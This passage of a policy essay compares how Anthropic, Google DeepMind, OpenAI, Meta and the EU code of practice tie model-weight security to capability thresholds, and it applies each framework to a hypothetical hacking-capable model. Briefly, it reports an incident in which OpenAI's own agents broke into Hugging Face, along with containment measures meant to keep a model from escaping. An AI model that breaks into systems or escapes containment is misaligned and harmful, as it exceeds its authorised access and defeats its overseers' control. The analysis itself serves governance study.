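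That text dates from April 2025 and may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

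Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as an automated attack on a well-protected corporate network. If a model would significantly help somebody bring one about, Meta rates it High, restricts it to a core research team and doesn't release it until the risk is lower. If the model would make possible an outcome that otherwise wasn't, and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta rates it Critical and stops development. Both ratings call for protection against hacking and theft, though Meta doesn't specify by whom. At Critical, Meta promises this protection only as far as it is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

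The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to state which attackers its security is meant to stop. The list must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the provider expects, and the provider must consider what its models can do now and are likely to do later. An earlier draft called for at least RAND's SL3, but the final version lets the provider choose the level and exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

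Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. But the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for these models whether or not the provider has signed.

| Trigger | Actor helped | Attacker to be stopped | Binding or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: automates an entry-level AI researcher | None named | Most attackers, chiefly non-state (ASL-3) | Company commitment, until February 2026 |
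| Anthropic, 2025: dramatically speeds up AI progress | None named | States (at least ASL-4) | Company commitment, until February 2026 |
| Anthropic, 2026: automates research in key fields | Any user, including teams backed by top-tier states | Strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime (about SL4) | No, a recommendation to the industry |
| Google DeepMind: help with CBRN weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers (SL2+) | Loosely, since the company can judge other security adequate |
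| Google DeepMind: help with cyber attacks | None named, though states may be interested | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers (SL2+) | Loosely, as above |
| Google DeepMind: speeds up AI progress | Anyone trying to build more powerful models | Crime syndicates and insiders (SL3) | Loosely, as above |
| Google DeepMind: automates AI research teams | Anyone with enough computing power | Leading state-sponsored groups (SL4) | Loosely, and recommended for the whole field |
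| OpenAI: High in any category | Novices, for biology and chemistry | External and internal adversaries of unstated ability | Company commitment, under revision |
| OpenAI: Critical in any category | Experts, for new biological threats | Unspecified, so development halts | Company commitment, under revision |
| Meta, 2025: High or Critical | Depends on the outcome | Hackers and thieves of unstated ability | Company commitment, qualified at Critical |
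| EU code: any model with systemic risk | Not used to choose the attacker | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | The code binds signatories, and the AI Act requires adequate security from everyone |

Google DeepMind's CBRN level and Anthropic's weapons thresholds follow the matching rule most closely. The highest AI-research thresholds at both companies lead to the same result as the rule, but mainly because the possible harm is so great. OpenAI and Meta base security on how dangerous the model is. Under the EU code, the provider identifies the attackers it expects, which should include a state that is likely to steal a model even if it would gain nothing from it.

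### One model under each policy

A hypothetical model from 2026 can help a science graduate make and use a known biological weapon but can't replace a world-leading specialist. It can also find and exploit unknown flaws in some well-defended systems without human help. It falls well short of every AI-research threshold.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the model's biology capabilities call for ASL-3 security. Its hacking capabilities add no further requirement because the policy sets no threshold for them. If Anthropic can show that the model is far enough from CBRN-4, ASL-3 applies and targeted state attacks are out of scope. The 2026 policy gives the same result for Anthropic but recommends only that other companies take precautions against opportunistic theft.

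Google DeepMind would probably find that the model had crossed both its CBRN and cyber thresholds. Each calls for SL2+, so the highest tier that applies is also SL2+.

OpenAI would rate the model's biological capability High. If its hacking capability is also High, the model needs the same security controls that the biology rating already required. If its hacking capability meets the Critical threshold, for example because it can exploit such flaws in *many* hardened critical systems, OpenAI must halt development.

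OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced the model's possible Critical rating in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) linked new work on monitoring, alignment and containment to Astra's hacking ability and to a July incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had paused some internal training, held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and begun to require a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

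Most of the measures in the November post are meant to keep a model from escaping, though some would also protect against theft. OpenAI now trains its frontier models on computers with no live internet connection, which also makes it harder to steal the weights during training. This protection is weaker once customers are using the model, because some of the machines that run it have to be reachable from outside.

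Under Meta's 2025 framework, the model would be at least High risk, so Meta would keep it within a research team until it had reduced the risk. Meta would have to stop development if the model made a catastrophe possible and no safeguard could prevent it.

Under the EU code, the provider would have to list non-state outsiders and insiders as threats. It would also have to list states if it expected them to attack, and it would be hard to argue that states wouldn't try to steal a model this good at hacking. A provider might still argue this, since Anthropic said in June 2026 that it didn't believe the most capable states were prioritising the theft of its weights. The code doesn't assign a RAND level even if the provider lists states, so the provider would still have to work out how much protection is enough.

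The results for one model therefore range from SL2+ to a halt in development. Biology explains little of this range, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all treat help to beginners as a reason for an intermediate level of security. They disagree mostly about hacking. If a state's cyber unit would gain meaningfully from the model, a developer that applied the matching rule to everything the model can do would need protection from that state, probably at about SL4. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies both call for less.

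### Whether separate thresholds are enough

A defender of the weapons thresholds can reply that nobody meant them to determine the security tier alone. On this view, a model that becomes dangerous in another way will cross a different threshold that requires stronger security, and until then it needs no extra protection. Anthropic took this approach in its 2025 policy and promised to add thresholds as it learned more.

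The reply works if every capability that would help an excluded attacker has its own threshold, each threshold measures the attacker's gain, and the company applies the strictest tier that any threshold requires. The reply was fairly strong when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because models were much weaker at hacking than they are now and Anthropic's policy covered AI research. It is much weaker for the models of late 2026, because they are much better at hacking and the policy still has no threshold for it. OpenAI's framework does better, since it has thresholds for both hacking and AI research and doesn't exclude any class of attacker.

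Even a complete set of such thresholds would miss some of what a state gains. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria are sensible for avoiding sudden catastrophes, but a government that uses a stolen model to read more intercepted messages, write better military software and break into a few more networks each month might never meet them, even though it could become considerably more dangerous over some years. A developer could reasonably decide that preventing this is a job for governments, or that it costs too much, but its decision to exclude states would then not rest on a finding that they gain little in biology.
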